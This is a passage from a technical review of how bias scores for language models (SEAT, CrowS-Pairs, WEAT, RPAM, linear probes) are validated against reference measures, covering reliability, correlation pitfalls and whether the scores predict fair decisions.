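CrowS-Pairs and the log probability bias score both use masked-token probabilities, but CrowS-Pairs agreed better with SEAT, which is cosine-based, than with the log probability bias score. The difference between cosine-based and masked-token methods therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that the log probability bias score uses the probability of the group word, while CrowS-Pairs uses the probability of the rest of the sentence.

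With only five models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and only two of these correlations do. The confidence interval around −0.49 runs from −0.96 to 0.69. The negative signs are also hard to interpret, because a higher value may not mean more bias in every score.

### What could explain the disagreement

A fair test of whether cosines and probabilities measure the same bias would change only the score. Schröder and colleagues did this in their comparison on retrained models, but the other comparisons also change other things, which differ from one comparison to another.

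| Study | Same model? | Same words? | Same sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Yes | Topic words only | Similar templates |
| Delobelle and colleagues, five models | Yes | No | No |
| Husse and Spitz | No | Yes | No |
| Schröder and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, but retrained | Yes | Yes |

Schröder and colleagues attribute the better agreement in their 2023 study to the shared test sentences. But their models had learned planted biases from similar templates, which could also have raised agreement.

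A researcher could isolate the effect of the sentences by running both scores twice on the same released models, once with shared sentences and once with different ones. Delobelle and colleagues' results suggest that shared sentences would increase agreement most when SEAT uses the start marker's vector. With the word's own vector, removing the template still left a correlation of 0.75, so using different sentences seems unlikely, on its own, to turn close agreement into no agreement.

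Two studies comparing bias scores with finished systems also show that the test material matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found almost no correlation between a model's internal bias score and its behaviour on a task (an R-squared of 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) matched WEAT's word lists to two tasks and found moderate to high correlations for pronoun resolution, but little or none for detecting hate speech. Matching the words may therefore be necessary for agreement, but not sufficient.

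The scores may also measure different things, since they are computed from different parts of the model. But noise can produce the same disagreement, because an unreliable score can't agree closely with any other score, even one that measures the same bias.

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations for tests of what models write and decide. They ran ten tests on ten generative models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

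Guey and colleagues added six weaker models to check whether the original ones were too alike to rank. One test's reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but agreement between the tests stayed at chance level. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. Noise is still a plausible explanation for the low agreement, though, because two of the other tests reached reliabilities of only 0.22 and 0.13. We would expect tests that noisy to have a correlation of only about 0.17 even if they measured the same bias. The study left out embedding-based scores because the service it used to run the models doesn't provide their vectors.

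## What does a correlation with a reference measure establish?

A high correlation between a bias score and a reference measure shows that the two put the same items in a similar order, with similar spacing. The correlation also depends on factors that have little to do with the score's quality, such as noise in the reference measure and how much the items differ in bias. Even a perfect correlation does not establish that a score of zero means no bias, or that a higher score in one model than in another means more bias.

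### Noise in either measure

Expressed as a number, the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that does not come from random error. If the errors of two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the reference)

Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.6, a probe has a reliability of 0.9, and the two would correlate at 0.8 without noise. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.59. With these reliabilities, even a score that measured exactly the same thing as the probe would correlate with it at only about 0.73.

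Researchers can also reverse the formula and divide 0.59 by √0.54 to recover the 0.8. The corrected correlation is useful for judging the idea behind a score, but anyone who applies the score once to one model still gets a noisy result.

The correction works only for random errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, notes that measurement errors can also be systematic. For example, if a score and a probe use the same test sentences, an odd sentence may push both towards "she", which raises their correlation. If the errors in the earlier numerical example had a correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.69, and the correction would raise it to 0.94 instead of 0.8.

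What counts as error in a bias score depends on the reference. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that when a score changes after retraining on the same text, either the score is unreliable or a different random seed has changed what the model learned. If the reference is the training text, both count as error, because the text has stayed the same. If the reference is a probe of the same retrained model, a real change in the model isn't error, because it should show up in both measures. A score's stability across training runs is therefore the right measure of its reliability for a comparison with text, but may underestimate its reliability for a comparison with a probe.

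### How reliable are the scores?

The most thorough study of reliability concerns static embeddings. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained word2vec and GloVe with 32 random seeds each on three corpora: a set of Wikipedia articles, a Reddit science forum and a Reddit history forum. They scored words against 23 gender pairs with three rules: the difference in cosines, RIPA, and a neighbour rule that takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours and subtracts the share that lean female from the share that lean male.

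For most words and most gender pairs, reliability across seeds was above 0.6, which is conventionally considered moderate or better. Reliability was lower for rare words. With word2vec on Wikipedia, about 0.1% of the full vocabulary had a reliability below 0.5, ten times the share among 10,000 common words. The choice of scoring rule accounted for 0.4% of the variation in reliability, while the choice between word2vec and GloVe accounted for 18%, so most of the instability seems to come from the vectors rather than the scoring rules.

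Du and colleagues also checked whether the words in a list, such as eight words for mathematics, gave consistent results. Most lists did, but consistency depended on the corpus. The mathematics list was consistent in the science forum but often inconsistent in the history forum.

Their 0.6 is the wrong reliability to use in the formula above. Their figure for "nurse" measures whether the word still scores higher on the same gender pairs when the seed changes. A correlation across occupations depends on whether "nurse" keeps its place relative to "plumber" after averaging over all the pairs, and that reliability could be much higher.

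### The spread of the planted bias

Suppose a score equals the planted female share plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its R-squared with the planted shares is the variance of the shares divided by the variance of the scores.

| Standard deviation of planted shares | Standard deviation of error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

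In 2021, Schröder and colleagues used the smallest and largest values as their limits. The score is equally accurate in every row, but it looks nearly useless in the first row and good in the last.

A researcher can produce the same effect without planting anything, by choosing which occupations to test. If five occupations have female shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, this score has an R-squared of 0.67. Keeping only the two extremes raises the R-squared to 0.80. Lists of strongly stereotyped occupations therefore make any score look better than it would on a random sample of jobs. The typical error, 0.2 in all these cases, is a better figure to compare between studies.

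### Scale and zero point

Correlation doesn't depend on a score's units or zero point, so it can't show whether two models are equally biased. In the following invented example, the score correlates perfectly with the female share in both models.

| | Female shares | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −0.04, 0, 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.04, 0, 0.04 |

The scores are identical, so anyone comparing the models by score would call them equally biased, but the occupations in model A are twice as far from an even split. If we add 0.04 to every score in model B, the correlation is still perfect, but the occupation that is 30% female now scores zero. A correction that brought every score to zero would then leave every occupation leaning male.

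Du and colleagues' three scoring rules had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with one another but scored low on an intraclass correlation, which also penalizes differences in scale. They conclude that the rules may measure very different aspects of bias, but a simpler explanation is that the rules have different units. For two scores with a correlation of 0.92, this intraclass correlation is 0.92 if they have the same spread but only 0.35 if one has five times the spread of the other. Du and colleagues write that the rules should agree in "normalised magnitude", but the calculation they describe includes no rescaling.

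They treat the scoring rules as raters and call this a test of inter-rater reliability. Van der Wal and colleagues object that it tests validity instead, because the rules are different instruments that may measure different things. Averaging more measurements reduces noise, but it doesn't make two scores agree if they measure different things.

To test the scale and zero point, a researcher could fit a line that predicts the planted share from the score in some models, then check whether the same line also predicts the share in others. Some occupations should have a planted share of exactly one half, to check whether unbiased words score zero.

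### Agreement does not pass along a chain

If a score agrees with a probe and the probe agrees with the training text, it is tempting to infer that the score agrees with the text. With moderate correlations, this doesn't follow. If the two known correlations are a and b, the third can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the gender results of Schröder and colleagues, SEAT correlated at 0.52 with the probe, and the probe correlated at 0.64 with bias in the training text. These two figures alone would allow any correlation between SEAT and the text from −0.32 to 0.99, because SEAT shares only 27% of the probe's variation and the text shares 41%, and these shares might not overlap. The actual correlation was 0.64, well above the 0.33 we would expect if SEAT were related to the text only through the probe.

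The third correlation is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, for example if a and b are both above 0.71. If both are 0.9, the third is at least 0.62. These limits assume that all three correlations come from the same occupations in the same models. They don't apply if one correlation comes from a study of released models and the other from a study of retrained ones.

### Words, models and directions

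A bias score can correlate perfectly with a reference measure across the words in one model but negatively across models, or the reverse, so one correlation does not establish the other.

| | Female shares | Scores | Average share | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Model C | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.8 | −0.01 |

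The score ranks the occupations perfectly within each model, but across models the average score falls as the average female share rises, because each model has a different zero point.

Conversely, a score can be good at ranking models but poor at finding the biased occupations in any one of them. If a score has an error of 0.2 on each occupation and the errors are independent, its average over 100 occupations has an error of only 0.02. If the models' average shares have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score has an R-squared of 0.86 across models. Within a model where the occupations' shares have a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores for individual occupations have an R-squared of 0.20.

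Van der Wal and colleagues liken a finished model, including its random seed, to a person taking a psychological test. Psychologists validate an intelligence test by comparing results across people, so the closest equivalent is to compare results across models. A correlation across occupations in one model is more like checking whether one person's answers to different questions are consistent. It is also much easier to obtain, because a single model supplies hundreds of occupations. Van der Wal and colleagues note that testing hundreds of people is trivial compared with testing hundreds of meaningfully different models.

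Judging a repair requires a third kind of evidence, that the score falls when the same model's bias falls. A researcher could get this by planting a strong bias in a model, retraining it on more balanced sentences, and correlating the change in the score with the change in the planted shares.

What a correlation establishes also depends on whether the scores keep their sign. Suppose four occupations have female shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and a score on which positive values mean a female lean gives them 0.04, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.04. The absolute values correlate perfectly with the distance from an even split, so they show accurately how biased each occupation is relative to the others. But the signed scores have a correlation of −0.6 with the female share, because they get the direction wrong for the two most biased occupations. An unsigned comparison would hide this error, which would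 matter a great deal to someone checking whether a model repeats the usual stereotypes or reverses them.

### What kind of validity each reference can support

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, which researchers support with several kinds of evidence. Three kinds involve correlations:

- Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, or of things that should be related to it.
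- Discriminant validity (van der Wal and colleagues call it divergent validity) means that a score does not agree closely with measures of something else. A gender bias score for German, for example, should not simply follow grammatical gender.
- Criterion validity means that a score agrees with an outcome that researchers accept as a standard. If the outcome is something the score should predict, such as how a finished system treats people, this is also called predictive validity.

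The same reference measure can support more than one of these, depending on how researchers use it.

| Reference | Convergent | Discriminant | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-token probe | Yes, as another measure of the model's associations | Yes, with a probe for a different bias | Only for how the model fills blanks |
| Counts in natural text | Yes, as a likely cause of the model's bias | Yes, with word frequency | Weak, because the result depends on how one counts |
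| Planted ratios | Yes | Yes, with ratios planted for a different bias | Yes, for associations in the training sentences |

Studies of bias scores have mostly looked for convergent validity. The experiments with shuffled text are among the few tests of discriminant validity, and cosine-based scores did badly in them because they followed word frequency.

Words whose definition fixes their gender, such as "aunt", could serve as another criterion because, unlike with "nurse", the right answer is undisputed. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) tested four popular measures on such words and found that they could not accurately predict the words' gender. It also found that results depended heavily on the chosen gender pair and on whether a word was singular or plural.

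Two scores can agree for the wrong reason, so convergent evidence is weak without discriminant evidence. Desai, Truong and colleagues examined this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using 56 benchmarks and 53 generative models. They adapted a design from psychology in which researchers measure several concepts with several methods. If the measures are valid, scores for the same concept from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different concepts from the same method.

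Among the bias benchmarks, by contrast, a benchmark's results for gender were closer to its own results for race than to another benchmark's results for gender. The models' accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of bias in question answering, also correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The correct answer to many BBQ questions is that the passage doesn't contain enough information, so a model with poor reading comprehension can look biased. Desai and colleagues caution that bias may have several dimensions, in which case low agreement between benchmarks need not mean that they are badly made. Their analysis also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise correlations between many of the benchmarks.

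The same design would work for cosine-based scores. Schröder and colleagues drew the gender, ethnicity and religion ratios separately for each occupation, so a gender score should be nearly uncorrelated with the planted ethnicity ratios. They report correlations only within each kind of bias. Correlating gender scores with the ethnicity and religion ratios would show whether SEAT's correlation of 0.64 for gender is specific to gender, and would require no new training.

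### Does either reference deserve to be called ground truth?

Schröder and colleagues describe their planted ratios as a ground truth. Van der Wal and colleagues hold that bias measures have no gold standard.

Planted ratios are a strong reference because the experimenters know them exactly and set them before computing any score, and nothing in the model can distort them. Counts in natural text are a weaker reference because different windows and word lists give different results. *Measurement and Fairness* describes a similar problem with COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in US courts, which defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are easy to count, but some are false and many crimes lead to no arrest. Similarly, how often "nurse" occurs near "she" can be counted exactly, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model learns about nurses from the text.

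Planted ratios and counts can both be objected to because they describe the training text, not the model. If a model fails to learn a planted ratio, an accurate score of that model should not match the text.

A probe avoids this objection because it measures what the model does. But it measures only one kind of behaviour, and its results change with the wording of the templates and the choice of fillers. Schröder and colleagues also treat the probe's result as the best a score could achieve, which their own data contradict, since SEAT matched the probe on gender.

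Treating an imperfect probe as the truth can lead researchers to choose the wrong score. Suppose a probe has a correlation of 0.8 with a model's real associations. Score A has a correlation of 0.9 with those associations, and its errors are independent of the probe's. Score B just copies the probe with a little noise, so it has a correlation of 0.95 with the probe.

| | Correlation with the probe | Correlation with the real associations |
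|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Score B | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Judged by the probe, score B wins easily, although score A is the better measure.

Planted ratios can reasonably be called "ground truth" for claims about the training sentences, and a probe can for claims about how a model fills those particular blanks, but neither is ground truth for a model's bias in general. They are most informative together. For religion, the probe and the planted text had a correlation of 0.65 with each other, while Direct Bias had correlations of about −0.1 with both. Since the two references agreed fairly well, problems with them are unlikely to explain Direct Bias's low correlations.

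### What a sound validation study would report

Current practice falls well short of this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They offer a checklist and suggest that researchers publish it as an appendix, explaining every item they skip. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes further, arguing that the idea of validity will help only if researchers apply the formal models of measurement theory to their results.

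For a bias score, a sound study would report:

- The intended use. Detecting a bias, ranking occupations, comparing models and judging a repair need different evidence. The study should also name the language, the kind of bias and the type of model it covers.
- Correlations within models and across models, separately, with the number of each. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.82, and narrowing this to about 0.1 either way would take some 160 models. Models trained on the same ratios, or from the same family, should not count as independent. Desai and colleagues handle this by resampling whole model families when they compute their intervals.
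- The reliability of the score and of the reference, across training runs, templates and word lists, along with the correlation before and after correcting for noise.
- The spread of the reference values and the typical error of the score in the same units, so that readers can compare studies with different spreads.
- The slope and zero point of the relation, and whether they hold in models that played no part in fitting them.
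- Signed and unsigned results, with the share of occupations for which the score gets the direction right.
- All three correlations between the score, the probe and the text, measured on the same items.
- Results where the score should find nothing, such as occupations with an even split, shuffled text and biases of a different kind.
- Every choice that used the reference itself, such as dropping models that failed the probe or sorting occupations by their planted ratios, with the results both with and without it.
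- The kinds of validity that remain untested. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a measure of gender stereotypes in search rankings, does this when it says that predictive validity can't be properly discussed without a user study.

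## Do scores that pass these checks predict what a system does in use?

A bias score that agrees with a masked-token probe and with the training text does not reliably predict how a finished system treats people. Some scores have predicted behaviour well when the score and the behaviour involved the same words and nearly the same task. The evidence that scores predict consequential decisions is much weaker.

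### What comes between a model and a decision

Developers usually adapt a model before using it to make decisions. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task, or write a prompt with instructions and evidence. Either step can change how much an association in the model affects those decisions.

Suppose a hiring system turns each application into a vector h and rates it by computing w · h, where w is a list of weights learned from past decisions. Replacing "he" with "she" in an application changes the rating by

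change in rating = w · (h_she − h_he)

A cosine-based score uses only the model's vectors, so it contains no information about w. If the past decisions gave no weight to the direction in which the two versions differ, the rating stays the same, but if they favoured men, even a small difference between the vectors can change it. Two systems built on the same embeddings can therefore differ greatly in how biased they are. Fine-tuning can also change the vectors.

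### Early results, 2021 and 2022

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made static word2vec and FastText embeddings more or less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors directly. They computed WEAT's effect size for each version and used that version to train systems for two tasks, in English and Spanish.

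Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT with system bias across hundreds of trained systems and found no correlation that held in general. They used two tasks. One was pronoun resolution. In WinoBias, the English test set, a sentence might mention a physician and a secretary and then use "he" or "she", and the bias is how much better the system does when the right answer fits the stereotype. The other was detecting hate speech, where the bias is the difference in performance between tweets about men and tweets about women.

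Studies of contextual models in 2022 also mostly found that bias scores were poor predictors of system behaviour. Yang Trista Cao and colleagues compared the two across 19 models and found no reliable correlation, even after correcting for mismatches between them. Masahiro Kaneko and colleagues found only a weak correlation for masked language models, and found that debiased models relearned social biases during fine-tuning.

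In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues found that changing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination in two tasks, detecting toxic comments and identifying people's occupations from their biographies. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than the original model's bias did. The original model still mattered somewhat, because simple changes to the fine-tuning data did not remove the discrimination either.

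These results are weaker evidence against a relation than they may seem. Cao and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because with 19 models a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant. None of their models had undergone debiasing, which probably limited how much they differed in bias. One exception is a 2021 study in which Xisen Jin and colleagues found that debiasing a model before fine-tuning could make the resulting system fairer.

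### Matching the words

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used maths and arts word lists for WEAT, which have little to do with physicians and secretaries. To remove this mismatch, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* took WEAT's word lists from the test data for each task. It used 45 versions of each embedding, more than twice as many as the 2021 study. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and system bias.

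| Task | Words from the task | Older WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For pronoun resolution, the correlation is strong only when the words match, but the two columns also come from different embeddings. The researchers altered associations between occupations and pronouns for the first column, and between gender and topics such as maths, arts and careers for the second. The second change may have hardly affected how the systems handled physicians and secretaries, so the low correlations in that column may come partly from the embeddings rather than from the words used in the score.

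The high correlations still show that changing these associations in an embedding changes the behaviour of a system built on it. But they probably overstate how well WEAT would rank ordinary embeddings, because the alterations spread the effect sizes over much of WEAT's range. A WEAT effect size of zero was also misleading, because the system's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others.

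The researchers suggest that matching failed for hate speech because a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful. Another likely reason is that there was little variation to predict. In their plotted results, the racial gap in precision varied by only about 0.03 between systems, while the pronoun gap varied by about 0.5.

### Predicting differences between words

Generative models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can compute a score from a model's next-word probabilities and then look at what the same model writes. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, propose such a score, the Relative Probability Association Metric. They insert a target word t into a template such as "These words are associated:" and read the model's raw score z for each attribute word as the next word. For an attribute word v in a set C,

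p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / (sum of exp(z(u, t)) over all words u in C)

For single-token words, this is v's share of the total probability of the words in C. If C contained only "he" and "she", this share would be the unmasking bias of a next-word model.

To measure how pleasant a word is, Hodel and colleagues use 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant attribute words and subtract the average share of the unpleasant ones from that of the pleasant ones. Since all the shares add up to 1, the result depends only on the pleasant words' total share S:

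pleasantness = (2S − 1) / 25

If the pleasant words get 80% of the probability, the score is 0.024. A few words to which the model assigns especially high probability can dominate this total.

For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, dividing by the total raised the correlation with people's pleasantness ratings from 0.02 to 0.85 with the template for longer phrases. This is probably because some target words make all the attribute words more likely, which inflates raw differences. Hodel and colleagues liken the version without division to the log probability bias score. But that score subtracts logarithms, which cancels any factor common to both words, so these correlations do not show that RPAM is better than the log probability bias score.

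RPAM is also not clearly better than cosines at matching human judgements. With the template meant for single words, its GPT-2 scores had a correlation of 0.79 with people's pleasantness ratings, compared with 0.76 for an earlier cosine-based method. For ratings of how related two words are, the correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.66.

In the main test of prediction, researchers asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to rate the pleasantness of 399 words from 1 to 5. RPAM scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the model's ratings for the 398 words that received a usable answer.

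This is a strong relation, but ratings by American college students from 1986 predicted the model's ratings even better, with a correlation of 0.89. RPAM's correlation with those human ratings was about 0.7. These figures imply that RPAM and the model's ratings correlate at only about 0.3 once we account for the human ratings. Most of RPAM's success therefore comes from measuring which words people find pleasant, and much less from detecting what is peculiar to this model.

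RPAM also predicted how models classified the sentiment of film reviews, with an F1 score of 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 (chance is 0.5). However, the researchers computed RPAM after that version of GPT-2 had been fine-tuned for this task, so the result does not show that a score computed before fine-tuning can predict what a model will do afterwards.

The words and reviews in these tests were mostly not about social groups. Hodel and colleagues chose them because they allow comparisons item by item, but how a model represents "sunshine" and "poison" is weak evidence of how it treats women or Black applicants. The task also closely resembled the score, since both measured pleasantness.

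In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested social bias in four generative models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used WinoBias sentences and measured how much more often a model linked an occupation to "he" than to "she". They first compared the probabilities of the two occupations in each sentence as continuations, and then asked the model a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

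The same approach gave lower and more variable correlations for other kinds of bias in question answering. The lowest correlation across models was 0.99 for socioeconomic status and 0.98 for age, but 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately used the same measure on both sides of the comparison, which avoids the mismatches of earlier work. But they therefore tested whether a bias persists when the prompt changes, not whether a separate score can predict it. The occupations are also strongly stereotyped as male or female, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

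The size of the bias changed even with a correlation of 0.98. The table shows the average bias of Llama 3 8B, one of the four models, in percentage points.

| Sentences | Before prompting | After prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 46.0 | 48.7 |
| Only one correct answer | 27.7 | 7.3 |

Prompting greatly reduced the bias when the sentence gave enough information to determine the answer, but did not reduce it otherwise. This suggests that an association matters most when a model has little other evidence.

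### Predicting decisions in different models

A model making a decision about a person often has plenty of other evidence. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on such decisions using Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite.

The researcher measured the association by giving each model a surname and having it divide 100 points between possible levels of status, such as the prestige of the person's university. To measure decisions, the researcher had the models rate 192 invented people applying for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared in otherwise identical versions with an elite surname, a common surname and no surname.

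| Model | Extra status points for elite surnames | Extra decision points for elite surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.20. With eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so we can conclude little from this figure alone. Comparing individual pairs of surnames within the models gave 80 data points and a correlation of 0.07.

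The small effects on decisions are stronger evidence than the correlations. In five models, Abdullah X ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. When decisions barely depend on the surname, an association score has almost nothing to predict. Gemini's strong association did not lead to a matching preference in these tasks.

The result may not extend to decisions made with less evidence. Every profile contained four relevant qualifications, and most prompts gave explicit weights for them. Removing the weights didn't reveal a reliable preference for elite surnames, but the profiles still included the qualifications. A task that gave only a surname and a vague description would be a harder test. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some runs and try prompts in English, but skipped both because the project had exceeded its budget of $6.75.

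### Does lowering a bias score make decisions fairer?

People who debias a model need to know whether its decisions improve when its score does. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested this on three generative models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They asked questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men":

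gap = |p(stereotypical answer) − p(other answer)|

Here each probability is an answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. The researchers then retrained the models to make the stereotypical answer less likely, the other answer more likely and the gap between them smaller. They also included a term in the training objective that kept the models' predictions on neutral prompts close to the original ones.

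Next, they fine-tuned the original and retrained models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from personal records. The table shows the average stereotype gap and, for each task, the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, before and after debiasing.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Income | Employment | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 to 0.059 | 0.308 to 0.303 | 0.051 to 0.045 | 0.050 to 0.118 |
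| Gemma-2 | 0.614 to 0.092 | 0.313 to 0.303 | 0.047 to 0.039 | 0.107 to 0.078 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 to 0.029 | 0.342 to 0.331 | 0.075 to 0.073 | 0.138 to 0.070 |

The decisions usually became fairer, but by much less than the stereotype gap shrank. The gap fell by 85% to 93%, while the difference in income predictions fell by only 2% to 3%. A simple statistical model without a language model had a difference of 0.326 on the same income data, so most of this difference probably comes from the records. This is consistent with Steed and colleagues' findings about fine-tuning data.

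Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across three measures. Arzaghi and colleagues describe the improvements as significant on all three, but in their table the p-value is 0.019 for two measures and 0.089 for the third, equal accuracy between men and women. They also had no control model that received the same amount of training on unrelated material, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the change.

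The debiased models also improved on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which were not used in the retraining. They are therefore less likely to have learned only to give balanced answers to one kind of question.

Prompts can also reduce bias without retraining, which can make earlier bias measurements misleading. When Sivakumar and colleagues began Llama 3 8B's prompts with statements that reversed the usual occupational stereotypes, the correlation between its new and original biases went from 0.98 to −0.62. The same approach left the correlation at 0.87 for Falcon 40B. Giving Llama 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, with more for its most biased occupations, cut its average bias from 27.8 to 15.1 points but left the correlation at 0.91. The original biases still predicted which occupations would be most biased, but not how biased they would be.

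### Three meanings of "predict"

These studies use "predict" for quite different comparisons, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them.

| Study | What is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Altered versions of an embedding | No general correlation |
| *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* | Altered versions of an embedding | 0.83 to 0.91 for pronouns, weak for hate speech |
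| Cao and colleagues | 19 models | No dependable correlation |
| Hodel and colleagues | Words within a model | 0.73 for pleasantness |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Occupations within a model, before and after prompting | At least 0.94 |
| Abdullah X | Eight models, and surname pairs within them | 0.20 and 0.07 |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | A model before and after debiasing | Mostly small improvements |

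The strongest results for generative models compare words or occupations within one model. They can help a developer find the occupations that need attention, but they don't show which of two models will make fairer decisions. Evidence from comparisons between models is weaker, and there is less of it. Altered versions of one embedding are a special case because researchers can make them differ in little except the bias being studied, whereas published models differ in many other ways.

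None of the four studies of generative models tests whether a cosine-based score predicts behaviour. They use scores based on next-word probabilities or answers to questions, so their positive results are not evidence that cosine-based scores predict behaviour.

### Text that rarely mentions a group

A linear probe is another way to detect bias in a model's vectors. Unlike a masked-token probe, it is a simple classifier trained to find a direction that separates, for example, sentences about men from sentences about women. Hai and Li (2026) argue in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that such probes look much better in tests than they would on realistic text, because every test sentence names a group and most ordinary sentences do not.

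They measure success by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random sentence from one group above a random sentence from the other. Chance is 0.5. If a share α of the sentences contains a word such as "man" or "woman", and the other sentences carry no information about the group, the highest possible AUC is

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here s is the distance between the two groups' average vectors, relative to the spread within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both, one or neither of the sentences names a group. When s is large, both values of Φ are close to 1, so with α = 0.3 the AUC is about 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755.

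Hai and Li tested six models, including BERT and Qwen2.5-7B, on gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named a group, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 cases, even though the models differed widely, with s ranging from about 8 to 40. When 30% of sentences named a group, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. According to the theory, a probe with 300 sentences needs at least 5% to 6% of them to name a group before it can reliably do better than chance, so failing to find bias below that level gives almost no information about the model.

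The drop in AUC is less troubling than the paper's title suggests, because Hai and Li assigned the neutral sentences to groups at random, so no method could have classified them better than chance. In real text, however, a sentence about a nurse is more likely to be about a woman even if it contains no pronoun. When Hai and Li made the labels of neutral sentences follow occupational stereotypes 75% of the time, the AUC for gender stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 even with very few gendered words.

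A model has to distinguish "man" from "woman" to understand them, so a perfect AUC on sentences that name a group is not evidence of bias either. A more relevant test used the probe trained on those sentences to rank neutral sentences about occupations, much as a cosine-based score compares "nurse" with a direction from "he" to "she". The probe separated stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. This is good evidence that the models encode occupational stereotypes, although it rests on only 16 occupations.

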